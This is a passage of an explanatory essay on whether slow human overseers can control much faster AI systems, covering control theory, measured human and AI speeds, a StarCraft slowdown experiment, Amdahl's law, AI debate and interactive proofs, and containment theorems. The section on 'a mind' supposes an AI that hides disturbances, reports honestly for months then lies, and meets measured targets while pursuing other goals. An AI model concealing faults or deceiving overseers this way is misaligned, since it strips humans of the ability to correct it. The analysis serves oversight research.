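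Responses also have to come often enough. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, point out that a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year will not keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heater. If a machine develops one of ten kinds of fault each hour, an overseer who can choose one of ten remedies each hour has enough variety. At *k* = 100, the machine develops 100 faults an hour, and the overseer can still deal with only one.

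The law counts only disturbances that need different responses, so it doesn't require a slow overseer to match a fast mind thought for thought. A vault door, for example, stops a thousand different burglary plans in the same way. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls this way of counting the key assumption in real applications. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) makes a similar point about scale. A large surface doesn't have to respond separately to every raindrop that hits it, and a controller can counter a large disturbance using only a coarse description.

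An overseer can also reduce the number of things the system can do. Chin and colleagues compare this to a delivery company that limits its drivers' discretion, which makes them easier to manage but less able to adapt. They also distinguish what a controller can do from what it will actually do. A regulator that could shut a system down but never would has less variety than its formal powers would allow.

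Having enough responses is necessary for control but doesn't guarantee it, since the right response can still come too late.

### Slow loops that govern fast ones

Engineers routinely use slow controllers to direct fast ones, an arrangement called cascade control. In an electric motor, an outer loop compares the motor's speed with the desired speed and sets a target for the current. An inner loop then brings the current to that target. *Robust Control Approaches for Minimizing the Bandwidth Ratio in Multi-Loop Control* (2022) notes that current changes much faster than the motor's speed does, so the inner loop is naturally the faster one.

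*On the Dynamics of Control* (2025) says that designers generally make the inner loop three to ten times faster than the outer one. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) says the factor should be at least five. If the inner loop is too slow, the outer loop reacts to a half-finished adjustment. Suppose the inner loop closes the gap to its target exponentially. In the time the outer loop takes to respond, an inner loop of the same speed still has 37 per cent of the gap left to close. One three times faster has 5 per cent left, and one ten times faster has less than a hundredth of one per cent. Designers therefore want a large difference in speed in this arrangement, although Wiener expected trouble when controllers on very different time scales work together.

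The inner loop has to be stable by itself and follow its target. According to *Stable Hierarchical Model Predictive Control Using an Inner Loop Reference Model* (2013), one way to guarantee stability when the two time scales are far apart is to have the inner loop reach its target within a single step of the outer loop. Some systems, including one for managing heat, lack this clear separation between time scales and need other methods.

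Matni and colleagues describe the same pattern in aircraft. A slow layer chooses the destination, a faster one plans the route, and the fastest makes constant small corrections. They also report an experiment in which a four-legged robot walked across stepping stones. With safety limits in both its planning layer and its fast control layer, the robot didn't miss a stone in 140 steps. It failed five times with the limits only in the fast layer and six times with them only in the planning layer. The numbers are small, but the slow layer seems to have done useful work that the fast layer couldn't do alone.

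The human body has similar layers. The optic nerve has about a million thin, slow fibres, which provide detail. The nerve from the balance organs has only about 20,000, but they are thicker and faster. Matni and colleagues describe a cycling game in which players followed a winding trail on a screen while a motor jolted the steering wheel. When players faced both at once, their errors were roughly the sum of their errors on each task alone. This suggests that slow planning and fast reflexes can work side by side without interfering much.

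Reactor operators and market regulators also leave fast responses to automatic systems, and countries do something similar with law. Sandberg notes that constitutions change slowly but constrain laws, which constrain policies. He says that if the connection between these layers breaks, there is no meaningful control.

Overseers lose control when a deviation has grown too large to correct by the time they can respond. Speed alone does not cause this. A fast process that settles at whatever target the overseer sets is easier to control than a sluggish one.

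### When the process is a mind

The theorems assume that the process being controlled, such as a stick being balanced, has no model of its controller and doesn't choose what to reveal. Matni and colleagues' model also gives the controller complete information about the state of the system and every disturbance so far. But an AI system may be able to predict its overseer's actions and hide its own.

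The limits on what a slow controller can achieve still apply when it faces a hostile mind. Such a mind can do at least as much harm as an unthinking process with the same powers, because it could imitate that process. An overseer too slow to stop a program that copies itself blindly is also too slow to stop one that copies itself on purpose. Matni and colleagues' formula already assumes the worst possible sequence of disturbances, so malice alone doesn't change the result as long as no disturbance is larger than the formula allows.

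Concealment makes control worse because it turns advance warning into delay. In the earlier example with ten bits per step, an overseer with full warning could keep the worst deviation to a thousandth of a unit. If the mind hides each disturbance until the overseer's response comes five steps late, the worst deviation is 31 units.

The data-rate theorem still gives a minimum rate, but meeting it no longer guarantees control, because the theorem assumes that whoever encodes the messages is trying to help the controller. A mind that writes its own reports could send millions of bits and leave out the one fact that matters. Noise can cause trouble even when the reports are honest. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* explains that some noisy links can fail for so long that the controller never resolves the uncertainty that builds up. A deceptive mind, unlike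 random noise, could report accurately for months and then lie at the decisive moment.

Ashby's law still holds when a mind chooses the faults, but it is harder to satisfy. An overseer who is ready for 999 of 1,000 faults will cope 99.9 per cent of the time if all 1,000 are equally likely. A mind that knows the overseer's plans can choose the remaining fault every time, or invent one that isn't on the list.

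The guarantee for slow outer loops holds only if the mind follows its target. Chin and colleagues argue that when part of a system sets its own goals, those goals must agree with the goals of the whole wherever the two affect each other. A delivery driver can learn the guitar after work without affecting the company, but must take the parcels where the company wants them to go. If a mind meets the target that the overseer measures while pursuing something else, the outer loop has no error to correct. Genes lost control in roughly this way when people kept sexual desire but used contraception.

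Much of this mathematics applies to linear systems, and even an honest mind may not be linear. In a linear system, a method that corrects small deviations also works on large ones. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* states that correcting small deviations and correcting large ones are fundamentally different problems in nonlinear systems. An overseer who has corrected many small mistakes by an AI system therefore can't assume that the same methods would work on a large one.

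The theorems don't show that people can't control a fast mind. A mind that notices and corrects its own mistakes is more like the hanging stick than the upright one, so its speed helps the overseer. Overseers would need to know whether a mind's mistakes shrink or grow and, if they grow, how large *a* is. Nobody has measured *a* for a mind, and *a* depends partly on how much a mind can accomplish with extra thinking time.

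## How much a speed advantage is worth: measurements and experiments

Whether a human overseer can keep up with an AI system depends on how fast each of them is. Psychologists have measured human speeds for more than a century. The speed of an AI system is harder to state, because it depends on whether one times a switch in the hardware, the output of a word or the completion of a piece of work.

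### How fast people react, read and decide

A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and longer to choose among several buttons. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews choice-reaction experiments in which people process about 5 bits a second. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing among eight equally likely buttons takes three bits and adds roughly 0.6 seconds. A driver often needs more than a second to see a hazard, recognise it and move a foot to the brake. An airbag's control unit decides within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash whether to fire the airbag, according to Sandberg, and electronics could already do this in the early 1970s.

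Understanding takes much longer than reacting. Most adults read ordinary prose at around 250 words a minute, so a 1,000-word memo takes about four minutes to read, not counting any time spent judging whether it is right.

Zheng and Meister, biologists at Caltech, collected measurements of many kinds of human behaviour and put the overall rate at about 10 bits a second. The rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person settles each second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is 10 bits a second. Hitting a key slightly harder doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Professional StarCraft players also manage about 10 bits a second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorise its position, one of about 2⁶⁵, in 5.5 seconds,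 which is also about 10 bits a second.

The same survey includes higher rates, such as 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so ten is a rough average, not a strict limit. Jiang (2026) adds in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the figure covers only high-level choices. It includes a person's decision to turn one face of a cube, for example, but not how they position their fingers, steady their grip and correct the movement by touch. Jiang also leaves open the possibility that people form plans faster than their bodies can express them.

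By the data-rate theorem, tracking a drift that doubles every week of the faster mind's time takes only about 1.7 bits a second at *k* = 1,000,000, so a person who processes ten bits a second could in principle track six such drifts. But the light receptors in a human eye take in more than a billion bits a second, and the brain has to find the ten that matter. The brain also works on one problem at a time. Zheng and Meister note that people who face two tasks at once consistently have to pause before doing the second, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A person watching several fast systems would also have to consider them one at a time.

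### How fast AI models write

Language models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. A rate of 100 tokens a second, or about 4,500 words a minute, is well within the range of large commercial models. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 18 eight-hour days to read what a model writes at that rate in one. Eighteen people could divide the text and finish it in a day, but none of them would have read all of it.

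Customers can also pay for more speed. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that these models generate tokens up to 30 per cent faster than the previous versions, and that a "Fast mode" makes them up to 2.5 times faster at double the price per token. If the ordinary rate is 100 tokens a second, Fast mode can raise the number of readers needed to keep up from 18 to 45. An hour of continuous output costs about $14 at the standard price of $40 per million tokens, and about $72 in Fast mode. In either case, paying people to read it all would cost far more.

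How soon a model finishes a job depends on how many tokens it uses as well as how many it generates per second. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens on coding tasks as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored slightly higher. At the same token rate, Astra would spend a third as long writing. An overseer would also have a third as much to read.

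Less text can make the overseer's job harder, because a model can also do some of its thinking without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tests Astra on problems it must answer without written reasoning ("chain of thought"). The paper estimates that Astra solves half of the problems that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes. If Astra answered a half-hour problem in ten seconds, it would be working 180 times as fast as a person, and the overseer could read only the answer. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, and the true figure could be as low as eight minutes or as high as an hour.

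### From transistors to *k*

These ratios are far below the 10 million that Critch got by comparing transistors with neurons, because *k* also depends on how many switches each kind of mind needs for a thought.

A chip that runs at a billion cycles a second and writes 100 tokens a second goes through 10 million cycles for each token, or about 13 million for each word, mostly to do arithmetic and to fetch the model's billions of numerical settings from memory. A neuron that fires 100 times a second fires 24 times while a person reads a word. The machine therefore takes more than 500,000 times as many steps per word, so its ten-millionfold advantage in steps per second shrinks to the same ratio of 18. A smaller model or a better chip design would need fewer cycles per word, so *k* can change a great deal even if transistors switch at the same speed.

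### Task length and task speed

The best-known measurement of AI progress, the time horizon, isn't a speed either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An AI system's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026 and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks.

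This definition measures only how long a person takes. An AI system that spent a month on a task that takes a person 27 hours would have the same horizon as one that finished it in a minute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no exact working times for AI systems, because these vary with the company that runs the model and with how the agent is set up. It says only that AI agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete.

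Even this speed advantage comes partly from the quality of the agents' thinking rather than its speed. METR attributes much of the advantage to agents taking fewer actions, since they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A human expert who already knew the answer would also finish sooner without thinking any faster.

The table collects these ratios.

| What is compared | Person | Machine | Machine's advantage |
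|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 100 firings a second | 1 billion cycles a second | 10 million times |
| Writing text | 120 words a minute | 4,500 words a minute | 38 times |
| Person reading, machine writing | 250 words a minute | 4,500 words a minute | 18 times |
| Simple reaction, compared with an airbag | 250 milliseconds | 15–30 milliseconds | 8–17 times |
| Whole software tasks | minutes to days | varies with the set-up | several times |

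The last row is the closest to *k* in practice, but it is also the least precise. It divides human time by machine time, and METR (2026) had measured the human time for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January collection and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size in the human times, a measured *k* of 10 could really be anything from about 4 to 23.

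Tasks don't get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

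The value of a speed advantage also depends on how often the faster system succeeds. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. Suppose that an agent works five times as fast as a person on a three-hour task, and that a person does the task from scratch whenever the agent fails. The agent takes 36 minutes, and the person's work adds an average of 97 minutes. The total is 133 minutes instead of 180, so the work is done only 1.35 times as fast. If checking the agent's result takes another 20 minutes, the work is done less than 1.2 times as fast.

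METR's tasks are also neater than most work, because they come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The speeds METR observes on tasks that agents complete may therefore apply to a much smaller share of ordinary work.

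### Slowing down one player

To test how much a speed gap matters, and not just measure its size, researchers can change a player's speed, keep its quality of thought the same and see how often it wins. In late 2024 one experimenter tried this with StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two sides mine minerals, build bases and fight in real time. Software described the state of the game in words to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, which summed up its situation and sent back a list of about ten orders. Replies took 6.2 seconds on average. The experimenter then added delays, which left the model's reasoning unchanged but made its orders later and less frequent. The opponent was the game's weakest built-in player, a program that follows fixed rules.

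| Added delay | None | 100% | 200% | 300% | 400% | 500% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per reply | 6 s | 12 s | 18 s | 25 s | 31 s | 37 s |
| Wins in ten games | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The model performed almost as well when it was slowed threefold, but lost every game when it was six times slower. Its orders went into a queue, so its side kept working while it generated new ones. The queue was enough until the fighting changed faster than new orders arrived. Nearly 14 minutes into one game, the model had more than 12,000 unspent minerals and an army consisting only of 32 workers. It correctly identified that it needed soldiers and the buildings to train them, but the enemy was already attacking its base.

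The experimenter had chosen such a weak opponent because the model was at a disadvantage even at its normal speed. In earlier tests by other researchers, the game had paused while the model was thinking, and the model had won 11 games out of 20 against a much stronger built-in player. When the experimenter let the game continue during the model's thinking, the model's win rate against that player fell to zero.

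Ten games per setting is a small sample. If the chance of winning were the same at 300 and 400 per cent, a gap as large as seven wins to two would still appear about 7 per cent of the time. But luck can't plausibly explain the fall from ten wins to none. GPT-3.5 was already an old model, and the software may have had a fault, since it blocked the building of one structure for a reason that doesn't exist in the game.

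A more serious criticism is that the model had never trained to play slowly. A good slow player would play differently, for instance by relying on defences that fire without orders and by putting more effort into its economy. The test may exaggerate how much slowness hurts a player. This matters if anyone uses such results to argue that slowing a machine makes it safe, because the machine might learn to cope with the delay. The critic suggested training players from scratch at many speeds, in a game as simple as Pong. The experimenter replied that a model with better reasoning might notice that it was too slow and change its strategy without any training.

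The same criticism gives some hope to human overseers. They are in the slow player's position, but they know it and can prepare, as people have done by building circuit-breakers and airbags.

### Games in which the other side has to wait

Chess players alternate moves, so a faster player gets more thought per move but no extra moves. In 1996 the psychologists Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon studied displays in which Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played about half a dozen strong opponents at once, with a clock on every board. Kasparov had to divide his time among all the games, so each opponent had roughly six times as much time to think about their game as he did. His results were only slightly worse than in ordinary tournaments.

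A sixfold handicap therefore did little harm to Kasparov's results, while a similar one turned the StarCraft model's ten wins into ten losses. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Kasparov had practised fast chess for years and the model had never practised slow StarCraft. But the games also differ in a way that matters for control, because a chess position stays the same until somebody moves, while a StarCraft position gets worse as the slow player thinks. A strong chess player can also recognise a good move almost at once. If a machine needs an overseer's approval before each action, the overseer's situation is closer to Kasparov's than to the model's.

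Chess programmers often test a program against a copy of itself that has more time. Doubling the time usually adds tens of rating points. A 70-point advantage would mean scoring about 60 per cent against the copy with less time. The gain shrinks as both copies get more time, because both play better and more games end in draws.

In 2021 the AI researcher Andy Jones measured how speed and training trade off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained many programs on boards of different sizes. Until the programs approached perfect play, one with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two games in three. A program trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well using about a fifteenth as much computation during the game.

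If training improves a program's quality of thought and its computation during play depends on its speed, then a program that thinks 15 times as fast could match one with ten times its training. This tradeoff has a limit, because more time can't improve a program that already plays perfectly, and programs reach perfect play sooner on small boards. Hex players also see the whole board and know every possible move, while an overseer of a real system usually lacks such complete information.

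### People and AI against the same deadline

RE-Bench, published in November 2024, was METR's first large comparison of people and AI agents given the same problems and the same amount of time. It used seven problems in machine-learning research. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

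The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the people, which explains their early lead. But they soon ran out of useful ideas, while the people kept improving. For agents of that time, speed helped most when the deadline was short.

Two years later, that result no longer holds for this kind of task. Kinniment and colleagues found that AI models usually match or beat skilled people at the coding and optimisation tasks in METR's collection. Models do less well at tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. A faster model of the same quality would have produced more designs in the same time, but they wouldn't have been useful either. The models also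 did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment from the end of November in which people had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two AI assistants, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was only a pilot with a single task. The participants themselves thought no faster, so an overseer who measured only how long the work took couldn't tell whether a team had gained a faster mind or a better assistant.

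### What faster thinking doesn't speed up

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors can speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. The same reasoning applies to a fast mind that sometimes has to wait. If a project spends a fraction *w* of its time waiting for things that thought can't hurry, and the rest of the work goes *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

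1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*).

| Share of the project spent waiting | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |

If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting, faster thinking can't make the project more than ten times as fast. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent travelling by horse and one spent choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast.

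A fast mind has to wait for machinery. Sandberg estimates that the response time of a moving part grows in proportion to its length. A crane that takes five seconds to swing its arm makes a mind at *k* = 100 wait more than eight subjective minutes. A faster crane would shorten the wait, but moving the same arm 100 times as fast takes 10,000 times as much kinetic energy.

Watching the world faster doesn't always help, either. Sandberg notes that the world is "dim and noisy" to fast sensors. A camera that takes 1,000 times as many pictures a second collects a thousandth of the light in each one. At a high enough frame rate, random variation obscures the image, and the mind has to wait for more light however quickly it can analyse the picture.

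Signals can't travel faster than light, and light in an optical fibre moves at about 70 per cent of its speed in a vacuum. A message from London to Sydney and back, a round trip of about 34,000 kilometres, therefore takes at least 0.16 seconds. A person on a video call barely notices the delay. For a mind at *k* = 10,000, it is equivalent to a 27-minute wait for a person, and at *k* = 1,000,000 to a wait of almost two days. So a very fast mind has to run on computers that are close together, or work as separate parts that often act without consulting one another.

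A faster mind still has to wait for suppliers, customers and courts to respond at their ordinary pace, and many experiments take the same time however fast the experimenter thinks. A trial of whether a drug prevents strokes over five years takes five years, and somebody testing a new training method for an AI model has to wait for the training to finish.

This kind of waiting is the *P* in the earlier condition for stopping a harmful plan, so it gives an overseer time to act. But speed can still matter a great deal over a short interval. Sandberg's example is Japan's earthquake warning system, which detects the first tremors and stops trains before the damaging waves reach them. A warning that arrives a second after the waves can't prevent a derailment they have already caused. Once the system is fast enough to stop the trains, further speed helps much less.

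### Thinking instead of waiting

A good thinker can often find a way to wait less, which lowers the *w* in Amdahl's law. If planning cut the share of time spent waiting from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the greatest possible speed-up would rise from 10 times to 100 times.

*If Anyone Builds It* makes this reply in its supplement, partly by comparing software with space probes. Programmers can test a change in minutes, so they write something that half works and then fix it. Engineers can't recall a probe for repairs, so they think much harder beforehand, fit as many experiments on board as possible, and include equipment they can use from Earth to run new ones. When trials are difficult to run, people replace some of them with thought, and a mind with thousands of years to think could replace many more.

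The supplement also suggests that an AI system could order one bacterium designed to make many drugs, instead of each drug separately. That would save a lot of waiting, but the bacteria would still have to grow. Even fast-growing bacteria take about 20 minutes to divide, which is 139 days for a mind at *k* = 10,000.

Its main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished $300 million under budget and in 13 years, a speed-up of only 1.15. But scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after their methods and equipment had improved, which suggests that the right methods could have made the whole project several times faster. However, those methods relied on sequencing machines that engineers had spent years building and testing, so the last two years don't include all the time the work required.

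The best current evidence about bottlenecks comes from AI research, where much of the work is thinking and programming. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) summarises an assessment METR published in November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

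A twofold speedup is small compared with how much faster these systems write than people do. Amdahl's law would give a twofold speedup if half of the old work now took no time and the other half took as long as before. The remaining half might be training runs, which faster thinking can't shorten, or decisions that people still make because the models' judgement isn't good enough. In the second case, better models could remove much of the delay. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

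## Can a weaker judge check a stronger mind? Theorems and experiments

An overseer who has time to read only a fraction of what a faster mind writes may still be able to check its answers, because checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. Finding them by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions. A person who is told "83 and 97" can confirm the answer with a single multiplication, no matter how fast the mind that found it was thinking. If the number has 600 digits, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but no published method would let an ordinary computer find the factors within a human lifetime.

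Computer scientists call the problems that a computer can solve quickly P, and those whose solutions it can check quickly NP. Most believe that some NP problems are not in P, though nobody has proved it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) apply the distinction to supervising AI. People can demonstrate some tasks, but for others, such as getting an oddly shaped robot to do a backflip, they can only judge the result.

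Some answers are harder to check because a weak judge needs to see more than the answer itself. For example, showing someone the best move in a game of Go doesn't prove that it is the best, because that also depends on every other move and the possible replies to each.

### Questioning an all-powerful prover

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power checks a claim by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power, who may be lying. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. If it is false, the verifier will almost certainly reject it, whatever the prover does.

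A common illustration uses a man who can't tell red from green. He holds two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says they are different colours. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she gets it right every time, but if they match, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Thinking faster wouldn't improve her odds, because she can't work out the result of a coin toss she didn't see.

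The method works for far more than coloured balls. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) summarises two of the main theorems. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier can check any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation's running time roughly doubles with each symbol added to the problem. The verifier's own time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. By the other theorem, a solution to a problem in NP can be rewritten so that the verifier gets evidence about whether it is correct by reading just three randomly chosen bits. Repeating the test makes the evidence stronger.

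These theorems apply only to tasks with a precise mathematical definition. They don't cover a question like whether a contract is fair, because the answer depends on what people think of its clauses, which nobody can write as a formula. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that the main theorems become false when the computation depends on a "black box" such as human judgement.

### Setting two machines against each other

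Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adding a second prover. In their version of debate, two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which said the most true and useful things. Each system is trained to win. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of argument to a point the judge can settle, so the judge doesn't need to think of the passport problem or compare every possible destination.

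Go works the same way. A beginner can't tell whether a champion's opening move was good, but if two equally strong players finish the game from there, the beginner can count the score.

A mathematical example shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million, and Bob says her number is wrong. Alice must then give a separate count for each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of these counts must be false, and Bob says which. They divide that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up to the previous total, and then whether one number is prime. If faster debaters used a range a million times as long, the judge would have to follow only about 20 more rounds.

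In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can use debate to settle every problem in the class that Shamir's theorem covers. In practice, the method depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say this has to be tested by experiment in each setting. In their small test, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

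The original theory allowed the honest debater an exponential number of steps, which no real machine could carry out. In doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Under suitable assumptions, the number of questions that a person has to answer doesn't grow with the length of the computation. For example, the debaters might show a person only a few sentences of a long contract, and they would need to show no more if the contract were ten times as long. But the debaters have to write out their reasoning in steps that people could have checked themselves, given enough time.

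The result closest to the problem of speed comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They count the bits of a debate that the judge has to inspect. Alice writes down every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, then checks that step against its inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, this takes at most

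log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

The judge needs to read about 23 bits to check a computation of a million steps. A debater running a million times faster could do a million million steps in the same time, and the judge would then need to read about 43 bits. At the ten bits a second that people manage in many tasks, the judge would take about four seconds instead of two, while someone trying to read the whole computation would have no hope of keeping up.

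However, Bob does most of the checking. He has to check a trillion steps in the time available, so he must be about as fast as Alice, and the overseer is relying on one fast machine to watch another. The judge also needs to know the rule that each step should follow, which is easy for an arithmetic circuit but much harder for a business plan.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that Bob will always be so helpful. They say debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They also mention arguments whose flaw is so well hidden that the opponent can't find it. They return to a single prover and prove that a verifier can rely on spot checks if the result is robust, meaning that a few wrong human judgements wouldn't change it. Suppose a result holds as long as no more than 1 per cent of the judgements behind it are wrong. If more than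 1 per cent are wrong, 300 random checks have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding an error, whether there are ten thousand judgements or ten million. The full method also has to establish that the prover asked the right questions. Overseers could make some results more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method works for all computations, because some results depend on every answer being right, and the verifier would have to check all of the answers.

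Most people who use AI deal with one model at a time, with no opposing model to challenge its answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that they accept an answer only if it passes a set of checks, each with a known maximum chance of passing a false claim. Three independent checks that each miss a false claim one time in ten would all miss it one time in a thousand. As long as the checks are sound, the model's persuasiveness would make no difference.

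### What no checker can settle

All these methods need something that can eventually settle the claim. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip whose result nobody ever reveals. Two brilliant debaters could argue about whether the coin landed heads, and the judge would learn nothing. A judge also can't settle how a five-year drug trial will turn out by questioning an AI system before the trial ends.

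*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. The proof uses Alan Turing's result from the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever.

Suppose a perfect harm-checker exists, and someone wants to know whether a harmless program T ever finishes. They write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T finishes, so checking it for harm would determine whether T finishes. This method would work for every T, which Turing proved impossible, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

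The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but it doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement. People can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers have proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, do what they should.

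Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that such proofs work for restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains, but argue that a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program and would take the state of the whole world as its input. CSER answers that people could design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs, and that solving difficult problems doesn't require running them. CSER has the stronger argument, though CSER grants that a system predictable in principle may still be far too complicated for anyone to predict in practice.

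An overseer can also avoid the theorem by accepting some mistakes. The perfect checker has to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A cautious checker that blocks whatever it can't prove safe would never let a harmful program through, but it would also block many useful ones.

The proof doesn't depend on speed. It applies even to a program that takes one step a year and an overseer who thinks a billion times faster than any machine. It also applied to the computers of 1950, and people kept control of those. Speed matters only if the question has a time limit, such as whether a program will do harm in its first million steps. A checker can answer that by running the program for a million steps in a sealed simulation, provided the simulation is accurate enough, but this may take as long as the program would have taken to do the harm.

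### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers can't yet test how people would supervise a superintelligence, so they usually have a weak AI model, or a person who lacks some information, supervise a stronger model.

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from answers supplied by a weaker one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that researchers want to know whether the strong model can outperform its teacher. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With their best method, it did nearly as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5, which was far better than the teacher but below what GPT-4 could do. The strong model had no reason to mislead anyone, so the experiment tested whether it could overcome its teacher's honest mistakes, not whether a weak overseer can catch a dishonest model.

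Early studies of debate had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about a text that the judge couldn't read in full. Judges did better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which debate didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Later studies using AI debaters found clear gains when the judge lacked important evidence, and smaller ones when the judge could see everything. Some of debate's early success therefore came from giving the judge information rather than helping the judge reason.

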